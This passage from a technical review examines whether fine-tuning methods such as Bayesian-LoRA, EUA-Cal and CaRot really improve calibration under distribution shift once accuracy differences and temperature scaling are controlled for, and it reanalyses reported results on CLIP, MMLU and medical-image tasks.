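Averaged over the six shifted sets, ECE was 30.0 points for LoRA, 14.7 for scaled LoRA and 12.4 for Bayesian-LoRA. Temperature scaling LoRA reduced Bayesian-LoRA's lead from 17.6 points to 2.4. Accuracy explains some of the remaining lead. If scaled LoRA and Bayesian-LoRA were both overconfident in every bin, subtracting the difference in accuracy from that lead leaves the difference in mean confidence, which averages 1.9 points.

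The accuracy adjustment matters more on individual datasets. Under the small shifts, Bayesian-LoRA's ECE leads of 1.3 and 1.1 points become deficits of 0.2 and 1.1 points after the adjustment. On engineering, scaled LoRA's ECE is 4.3 points lower, but its accuracy is 6.9 points higher, so Bayesian-LoRA would lead by about 2.6 points at equal accuracy. On law, where the accuracies are almost equal, Bayesian-LoRA keeps nearly all of its 6-point lead.

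These remaining leads are uncertain because the scaled baseline's ECE on the four large shifts has a standard deviation of 4.6 to 6.0 points over the three seeds. Temperature scaling can't change a model's answers, but the scaled LoRA row is 3.2 points more accurate than the LoRA row on engineering and 1.0 points less accurate on ARC-E. The two rows must therefore describe different sets of fine-tuned models.

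The comparison also applies temperature scaling to LoRA but not to Bayesian-LoRA. Bayesian-LoRA has an ID ECE of 5.7 points on OBQA, but the direction of the error is unknown. If it is underconfident on OBQA, recalibrating it would add roughly 5.7 points to its OOD gaps, raising its ECE to about 16.8 on computer science, 22.2 on law and 18.6 on health, nearly the same as scaled LoRA's. If it is overconfident on OBQA, recalibration would widen its lead.

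Underconfidence is plausible because Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing. They say that all methods share the same settings, but the results make it doubtful that the baselines used smoothing. On WinoGrande-S, a two-choice task, ordinary LoRA was 68% accurate with a log loss of 2.75. If right answers contributed no loss, the average loss per wrong answer was about 8.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0002 for the correct option. Label smoothing discourages such extreme confidence. If only Bayesian-LoRA used it, some of the reported gain comes from label smoothing.

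Lin and colleagues explain their results by saying that a fixed rescaling no longer fits under severe shift, while training with uncertainty builds that uncertainty into the weights. Their evidence mostly fits this explanation, as Bayesian-LoRA's lead over scaled LoRA is larger under large shifts on three of the four datasets. It also has lower log loss on five of the six shifted sets. But the probabilities are still poor. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that gave each option 25% would have a log loss of 1.39. On the law questions, Bayesian-LoRA's log loss was 1.42 and scaled LoRA's was 1.65.

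A simpler method, a Laplace approximation that estimates uncertainty about the weights after ordinary LoRA training, had the lowest ECE on both small shifts (5.5 and 3.1 points) and on engineering (12.8). Like temperature scaling, it needs no change to the main training run.

Another experiment nearly satisfies both controls but has no OOD test. On mathematics problems, a fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter Qwen model (the baseline) had an accuracy of 61.8%, and its Bayesian-LoRA version had 61.9%. The ECE of the written reasoning was 9.0 points for the baseline and 6.3 for the Bayesian-LoRA version. Temperature scaling barely changed the baseline, so a simple error in the overall level of confidence probably doesn't explain the gap in ECE.

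### Anchoring a model to its early predictions

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* that ECE often reaches its minimum early in training. After that, accuracy improves only slightly while calibration gets much worse. They report this pattern for image networks and for Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on multiple-choice questions.

EUA-Cal first trains a model up to the early epoch that looks best on validation data and freezes a copy. It then trains the model with two added penalties. The first penalises the model for moving its probabilities away from those of the frozen copy. The second penalises it for departing from class probabilities computed from the frozen copy's features. To compute these, the method averages the features over the examples of each class, giving more weight to examples that the copy classified confidently, and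 converts each example's similarity to these averages into probabilities.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned three 8-billion-parameter language models with LoRA on four question sets. They compared EUA-Cal with label smoothing, Mixup and several other training methods, but not with temperature scaling. They note that post-hoc methods perform poorly under distribution shift, but that is a weak reason to omit temperature scaling when the calibration tests use ID data, where it works best. Their OOD experiments test detection, meaning whether a model's scores can separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Detection doesn't require confidence to match accuracy, so these results can't replace measurements of OOD accuracy and ECE.

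Ranjan and colleagues had already found that the best temperature rises during training. If later training mainly made the logits larger, we would expect an early checkpoint to have good raw ECE. Scaling the later model's logits by a temperature would then recover the early model's calibration while keeping the later model's accuracy.

Xie and colleagues make a stronger claim, about a problem that a temperature could not fix. They divided CIFAR-10 images by how confident the model was early in training. With ordinary training, the model gradually became almost as confident on the images it had been uncertain about as on the others. If this also happens on test data, and many of those uncertain answers are wrong, the model has lost refinement as well as gained confidence. Comparing the AUROC of early and late checkpoints on held-out data would show whether the model lost refinement or only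 gained confidence. Comparing their log losses after fitting a separate temperature to each would also show this.

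## Image and vision-language models: which advantages survive

Research on image models more often includes the controls that most language-model papers lack. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues tested whether newer, more accurate networks were still worse calibrated, as Guo and colleagues had reported in 2017. Across their 180 classifiers, the most recent models were among the best calibrated, especially those that don't use convolutions, such as vision transformers. Calibration also worsened less with model size and distribution shift than in older generations. On out-of-distribution data, more accurate models tended to be better calibrated.

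Arithmetic could explain most of that correlation, but not the differences between model families. Vision transformers kept a lower ECE than BiT networks after temperature scaling and at equal accuracy, and more pretraining data did not close the gap. Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture is a major determinant of calibration. A fine-tuning method can't change the architecture of the model it starts from, so the remaining question is whether two methods applied to the same network still differ in ECE after the same two controls.

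### Five ways to fine-tune CLIP

Oh and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder on ImageNet and tested it on five shifted datasets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) and ObjectNet (photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions). They compared CaRot with full fine-tuning, LP-FT, FLYP and Lipsum-FT, which adds a penalty based on image-text similarity to the classification loss.

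CaRot starts from FLYP's contrastive loss and adds two terms:

- An orthogonality penalty acts on the matrix that produces the final image features. It pushes the matrix's columns towards unit length and right angles to each other, which stops the features from collapsing onto a few directions.
- Self-distillation uses a second copy of the network, the teacher, whose weights are a slowly updated running average of the model's own weights. The model incurs a penalty when its probabilities for matching images to captions differ from the teacher's.

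The contrastive loss alone treats one caption as entirely right and all the others as entirely wrong, which rewards certainty. The teacher's probabilities are softer, by an amount that depends on the example. Oh and colleagues chose the strength of both terms from ImageNet measurements, without using OOD labels.

The table gives accuracy and ECE, with averages over the five shifted sets. The last column uses the temperature that minimises each method's ECE on ImageNet.

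| Method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE | Shifted accuracy | Shifted ECE | Shifted ECE, ID temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 | 5.7 | 58.4 | 7.4 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.5 | 8.8 | 57.5 | 21.9 | 12.6 |
| LP-FT | 82.5 | 5.1 | 59.9 | 14.7 | 9.8 |
| FLYP | 82.7 | 6.4 | 59.4 | 18.4 | 12.2 |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.3 | 3.8 | 61.0 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 4.7 | 62.6 | 7.9 | 9.3 |

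The published zero-shot figures after scaling repeat FLYP's in every column, probably because of a copying error, so the table omits them.

Before recalibration, CaRot had the highest accuracy under distribution shift of any method and the lowest ECE under shift of any fine-tuned model. Its ECE was 14.0 points lower than full fine-tuning's and 6.8 points lower than LP-FT's. Recalibrating on in-domain data reduced those gaps to 3.3 and 0.5 points.

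### Splitting the lead into accuracy and confidence

The paper doesn't report mean confidence, but if every bin is overconfident, a method's lead in ECE over full fine-tuning equals its lead in accuracy plus the amount by which its mean confidence is lower. The next table applies this to each method on the five shifted sets. The confidence columns are estimates, and a negative value means the method was more confident than full fine-tuning.

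| Method | Accuracy lead | ECE lead as trained | Part from confidence | ECE lead, ID temperature | Part from confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-FT | 2.4 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| FLYP | 1.9 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −1.5 |
| Lipsum-FT | 3.5 | 12.7 | 9.2 | 2.6 | −0.9 |
| CaRot | 5.1 | 14.0 | 8.9 | 3.3 | −1.8 |

Before recalibration, lower confidence accounts for most of every method's lead except FLYP's. After recalibration, accuracy accounts for nearly all of LP-FT's lead. For the other methods, accuracy alone would produce a larger lead than the one measured.

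These estimates are rough for two reasons. First, some bins are probably underconfident, particularly on ImageNet-R, where recalibrated ECEs were only 4 to 5 points. Without ImageNet-R, the confidence part after recalibration is 1.1 points for LP-FT, 0.1 for Lipsum-FT, −0.4 for CaRot and −1.5 for FLYP. Second, a point of accuracy usually lowers ECE by less than a point. If confidence averaged 30 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, each point of accuracy would lower ECE by 0.7 points, and CaRot's and Lipsum-FT's recalibrated leads over the five sets would be within 0.3 points of what their accuracy predicts. Only LP-FT keeps a lead under all of these assumptions, and that lead is small.

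Recalibration also left an ECE of 3.8 to 4.6 points on ImageNet, the dataset used to choose the temperatures. With 50,000 images, sampling noise probably explains little of that error. Some of the ECE that remains under shift may therefore come from miscalibration already present on ImageNet.

CaRot's remaining lead over its closest rivals, LP-FT and Lipsum-FT, comes almost entirely from ImageNet-Sketch. Recalibrated ECE on that dataset was 8.0 points for CaRot, 10.3 for LP-FT and 11.7 for Lipsum-FT, while the averages on the other four datasets were 9.6, 9.7 and 9.6. CaRot was 2.4 points more accurate than LP-FT on ImageNet-Sketch, which is enough to explain its 2.3-point lead in ECE. It was only 1.3 points more accurate than Lipsum-FT, so accuracy can't explain about 2 points of its 3.7-point lead.

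### Why a temperature made CaRot worse

Recalibration raised CaRot's ECE under shift from 7.9 to 9.3 points. Oh and colleagues explain that CaRot already adjusts its confidence for each example during training, whereas a single temperature applies the same correction to every example. Another explanation is that CaRot was underconfident on ImageNet, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence everywhere. Their results for different strengths of self-distillation support this second explanation.

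| Distillation strength | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE | Shifted accuracy | Shifted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5 | 6.5 | 59.5 | 18.0 |
| 0.5 | 83.1 | 4.8 | 61.4 | 13.8 |
| 1.0 | 83.2 | 3.9 | 62.2 | 10.0 |
| 1.5 (CaRot) | 83.1 | 4.7 | 62.6 | 7.9 |
| 2.0 | 82.7 | 6.3 | 62.5 | 7.8 |

As distillation gets stronger, ECE on ImageNet falls and then rises, while ECE under shift keeps falling. This would happen if distillation lowered the model's confidence on all data, taking it from overconfident to underconfident on ImageNet while it stayed overconfident on most shifted images. As this explanation predicts, recalibration raised ECE on four of the five shifted sets and lowered it on ImageNet-R, where CaRot was most accurate and so most likely to be underconfident. Part of CaRot's raw lead under shift therefore seems to come from being underconfident on ImageNet before recalibration,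 as with the invented method C.

Oh and colleagues also compared self-distillation with ordinary label smoothing, adding each to the same contrastive loss and orthogonality penalty. Label smoothing lowered shifted ECE from 18.0 to 12.6 points with almost no change in accuracy (59.5% to 59.6%), so its gain came from lower confidence. Self-distillation's ECE was another 4.7 points lower, and about 3 points of that difference correspond to its higher accuracy.

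Two comparisons in the paper happen to match methods on shifted accuracy. The first uses WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of zero-shot CLIP. Applied to full fine-tuning, it reached 62.4% on the shifted sets, nearly the same as CaRot, with an ECE of 12.1 points against CaRot's 7.9. The second uses a smaller CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder, for which FLYP and CaRot both had a shifted accuracy of 42.7% and nearly identical ImageNet accuracy. CaRot's average ECE was 17.1 points against 21.3 for FLYP. (The detailed table prints the same CaRot figure for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, so this average is right only if one of them is a misprint.)

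Accuracy can't explain either lead, but there are no temperature-scaled results for these models. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 versions of CaRot and FLYP had ECEs of 4.7 and 5.2 points. If both were overconfident on ImageNet, subtracting these errors would leave CaRot ahead, with a gap of about 12 points against FLYP's 16. If CaRot was underconfident, as the larger model seems to have been, its recalibrated gap would be about 22 points and FLYP would be ahead. Reporting the signed gap between confidence and accuracy on ImageNet would show which case holds.

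### What a shared upper bound establishes

The theory behind CaRot is that one quantity limits both classification error and calibration error on OOD data, so that a method which lowers it can improve both. For a classifier h that gives a probability for one of two classes, the first inequality is

$$\underbrace{\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(h)}_{\text{OOD calibration error}} \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(h) + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \Delta + (\text{sampling term})$$

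ε is the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and calibrated ones, and d is the number of image features. Δ is the lowest total ID and OOD error that any single classifier of the kind considered could reach. The sampling term shrinks as the ID dataset grows. σ_min is the smallest singular value of the covariance matrix of the ID features after each feature is rescaled to unit variance.

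A small σ_min means that the ID features barely vary in some direction. Two classifiers can then agree on almost all ID data but treat that direction differently, so they will disagree on OOD data that vary along it. The orthogonality penalty is meant to reduce this problem by raising σ_min, while self-distillation is meant to lower the ID calibration error.

The second inequality has the same right-hand side, but its left-hand side is

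$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[(h-y)^2] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[c^2] - 1$$

where y is the true label and c is the true frequency of the class among inputs that receive the same probability. Oh and colleagues describe this as a bound on classification error plus sharpness, the tendency of the true frequencies to lie near 0 or 1. They derive it from the decomposition of the Brier score into calibration error and refinement error:

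$$\mathbb{E}[(h-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(h-c)^2] + 1 - \mathbb{E}[c^2]$$

Moving the last two terms to the left leaves only the calibration error on the right, so the second inequality is the first one rewritten, and both limit calibration error. (With a single output and labels of 0 and 1, the constant should be the share of positive labels, which makes the inequality looser but still true.) Limiting classification error would also require limiting the refinement error, 1 − E[c²], which the right-hand side does not do. For example, the model that always answers "cat" has no calibration error but misclassifies every dog.

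The bound is also too loose to constrain any real model. Each rescaled feature has a variance of 1, so the singular values of the covariance matrix average 1 and the smallest can't exceed 1. The term d/σ_min is therefore at least d, which is 512 for this CLIP model, while the calibration error on the left-hand side can't exceed 1. The inequality holds for every classifier, so lowering the right-hand side from 5,000 to 1,000 would not force the OOD error to change.

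Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound "seems quite loose" and that its assumptions only partly hold. For example, it requires every pair of features to follow a joint normal distribution, which they justify with results about infinitely wide networks. They support the approach with experiments, including one in which they trained 111 small networks on artificial data with 1,000 features. The average of 1/σ_min and ID calibration error correlated strongly with OOD errors. With both penalties, the best networks had an OOD ECE of 16.0 points, compared with 24.8 without them, and their squared error fell from 0.258 to 0.188. However, the reported values of σ_min range from 2.1 to 6.6, above the theoretical maximum of 1, so the experiment must have measured a differently scaled quantity.

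The correlation suggests that these ID measurements are useful warning signs, but it can't separate accuracy gains from calibration gains because squared error and ECE fell together. The orthogonality penalty, which the theory motivates most directly, did little for the CLIP model's calibration. Adding it to the contrastive loss lowered ECE under shift from 18.4 to 18.0 points. Adding it to the contrastive loss with self-distillation raised ECE from 7.7 to 7.9 points and accuracy by 0.3 points. Self-distillation provided almost all of the improvement in ECE.

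### Zero-shot CLIP against its fine-tuned versions

In the experiments on CaRot, zero-shot CLIP had a lower ECE under shift than any fine-tuned version before any recalibration. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) tested this more widely, on 84 zero-shot CLIP models, 44 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 127 other ImageNet classifiers. For calibration, they fitted a temperature for each model on half of the ImageNet validation images, then measured ECE and log loss on the other half and on several shifted sets.

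Before scaling, zero-shot CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated than other models. Their calibration depended heavily on the pretraining data. Some models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, had a much higher ECE than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Earlier reports that CLIP was well calibrated relied mainly on the original models, which were trained on WIT, a private dataset. The next table gives the paper's averages over the test sets, which it rounds to whole points.

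| Zero-shot model | Pretraining data | Accuracy | ECE as trained | ECE, ID temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | WIT | 59 | 6 | 6 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million pairs | 61 | 13 | 5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 64 | 13 | 5 |
| ViT-L/14 | WIT | 72 | 6 | 5 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million pairs | 68 | 17 | 6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 72 | 11 | 4 |

The WIT model and the larger LAION ViT-L/14 model have the same accuracy. Before temperature scaling, the WIT model's ECE was 5 points lower. After scaling, it was 1 point higher, which is too small a difference to matter with rounded figures. The WIT data's advantage before scaling therefore came from a difference in overall confidence. But temperature scaling doesn't make every model equally well calibrated. ViTamin-L, a vision-language model with another encoder design, was the most accurate of a group of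 models trained in different ways (79%), but its ECE was 21 points before scaling and 17 after.

After temperature scaling, zero-shot CLIP models were consistently better calibrated than the other groups, including fine-tuned CLIP, by both ECE and log loss. Their in-distribution temperatures also worked on the shifted sets. On ImageNet-A, scaling lowered the calibration error of CLIP models but not that of the others. Ovadia and colleagues and Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found that in-distribution temperatures often fail under shift.

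A likely reason is that ImageNet is not really in-domain data for a zero-shot model, which never trained on it, so a temperature fitted there already reflects performance on unfamiliar images. The accuracy figures from the CaRot experiments are consistent with this. Zero-shot CLIP lost 9.9 points of accuracy between ImageNet and the shifted sets, while full fine-tuning lost 24.0. After recalibration, the OOD signed gap is the fall in accuracy minus the fall in confidence, so for the same fall in confidence, a model that loses less accuracy is less overconfident.

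This also limits what we can conclude about fine-tuning from the zero-shot advantage. Full fine-tuning of CLIP left shifted accuracy almost unchanged (58.4% to 57.5%) but raised ImageNet accuracy by 13 points. After recalibration, the fine-tuned model's confidence has to match its higher ImageNet accuracy, so it starts higher and has to fall further on shifted images. Zero-shot CLIP is better calibrated on those images, but choosing it means giving up most of what fine-tuning achieved on ImageNet.

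Tu and colleagues also applied several robust and low-parameter fine-tuning methods to four of the original CLIP models. LP-FT and WiSE-FT slightly raised calibration error before scaling, but this increase disappeared after scaling. FLYP improved accuracy but stayed overconfident even after scaling. Three methods that change few or no weights inside CLIP kept the model's calibration: CoOp, which learns the words of the text prompt; PromptSRC, which also learns prompts; and Tip-Adapter, which adds a small module.

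The CaRot experiments also found LP-FT better calibrated than FLYP under shift. After recalibration, LP-FT had an ECE of 9.8 points and FLYP had 12.2. Their shifted accuracy was similar (59.9% and 59.4%), so accuracy can explain at most about half a point of the ECE difference. LP-FT's lead is among the better-supported advantages for image models because it appears in two studies and remains after in-domain recalibration at nearly equal accuracy. Tu and colleagues plot their results without listing the values, so their comparison confirms the order but not the size of the lead.

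### Training losses and recalibration on eight tasks

CLIP and ImageNet dominate this literature, and results on them may not hold for other kinds of images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, used eight tasks with natural shifts. Four use medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays, retina photographs and tissue slides), with shifts caused by a new scanner, hospital population or staining method. The others include wildlife photographs from new locations and a shift from photographs to other image types, such as drawings.

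They trained 420 models. Six architectures started from random weights, and four or five pretrained models, including CLIP and DINOv2, went through fine-tuning. Each combined with five training losses:

- ordinary cross-entropy
- label smoothing
- entropy regularisation, which rewards the model for spreading out its probabilities
- focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies confidently
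- label smoothing and entropy regularisation together

Without recalibration, the combined loss gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks for models trained from scratch, and on two of them its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. The losses had similar accuracy, so this lead came from differences in confidence. After post-hoc recalibration, no loss consistently beat cross-entropy. Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that calibration-specific training is unnecessary for people who recalibrate, and recommend the combined loss for those who won't. This is the broadest evidence here that a large, repeatable lead in raw calibration can be independent of accuracy and still disappear after recalibration.

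They also compared temperature scaling with more flexible methods, including one designed for shifted data. The choice of method mattered less than the choice of calibration data. Adding a few images of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, improved calibration under shift for every recalibration method and every loss. About one texture image for every ten in-distribution images worked well. With these images, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as the specialised method, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

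On five of the eight tasks, better calibration under shift came with worse in-domain calibration, especially for recalibration with texture images. A model can't classify a texture correctly when none of the classes fits, so these images probably raise the fitted temperature and lower confidence on everything. That would make the model underconfident in domain and offset part of its overconfidence under shift. A practitioner who expects shifted data may reasonably accept this tradeoff. But in a comparison of fine-tuning methods, recalibrating with texture images would bring back the difference that in-domain recalibration removes, unless every method got the same images.

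Similarly, ensembling three models by averaging their probabilities improved calibration both in domain and under shift. Recalibrating each model before averaging worked best under shift, and recalibrating the average worked best in domain. Averaging can't raise mean confidence, so an average of well-calibrated models tends to be underconfident in domain, which again offsets overconfidence under shift. Adding texture images often made the ensembles worse on shifted data too, perhaps because the two together lowered confidence too much.

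Classifiers fine-tuned from pretrained models were better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch, regardless of recalibration method. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute this to pretraining rather than model size, because the advantage remained when they accounted for size. But the fine-tuned classifiers were also more accurate, and the improvement was clearest in the Brier score, which falls as accuracy rises. Without a comparison at equal accuracy, we don't know how much of the improvement comes from better confidence estimates.

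This result may still be consistent with Minderer and colleagues' finding that extra pretraining data barely changed recalibrated ECE. Their smallest pretraining set already had 1.3 million images, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretrained models with models that had no pretraining. The measurements also differ, since the BiT figures come from a single task after temperature scaling. The eight-task study varied the loss and the pretrained model but did not include LP-FT, FLYP or CaRot, so we can't tell from it whether LP-FT's small lead extends beyond ImageNet.
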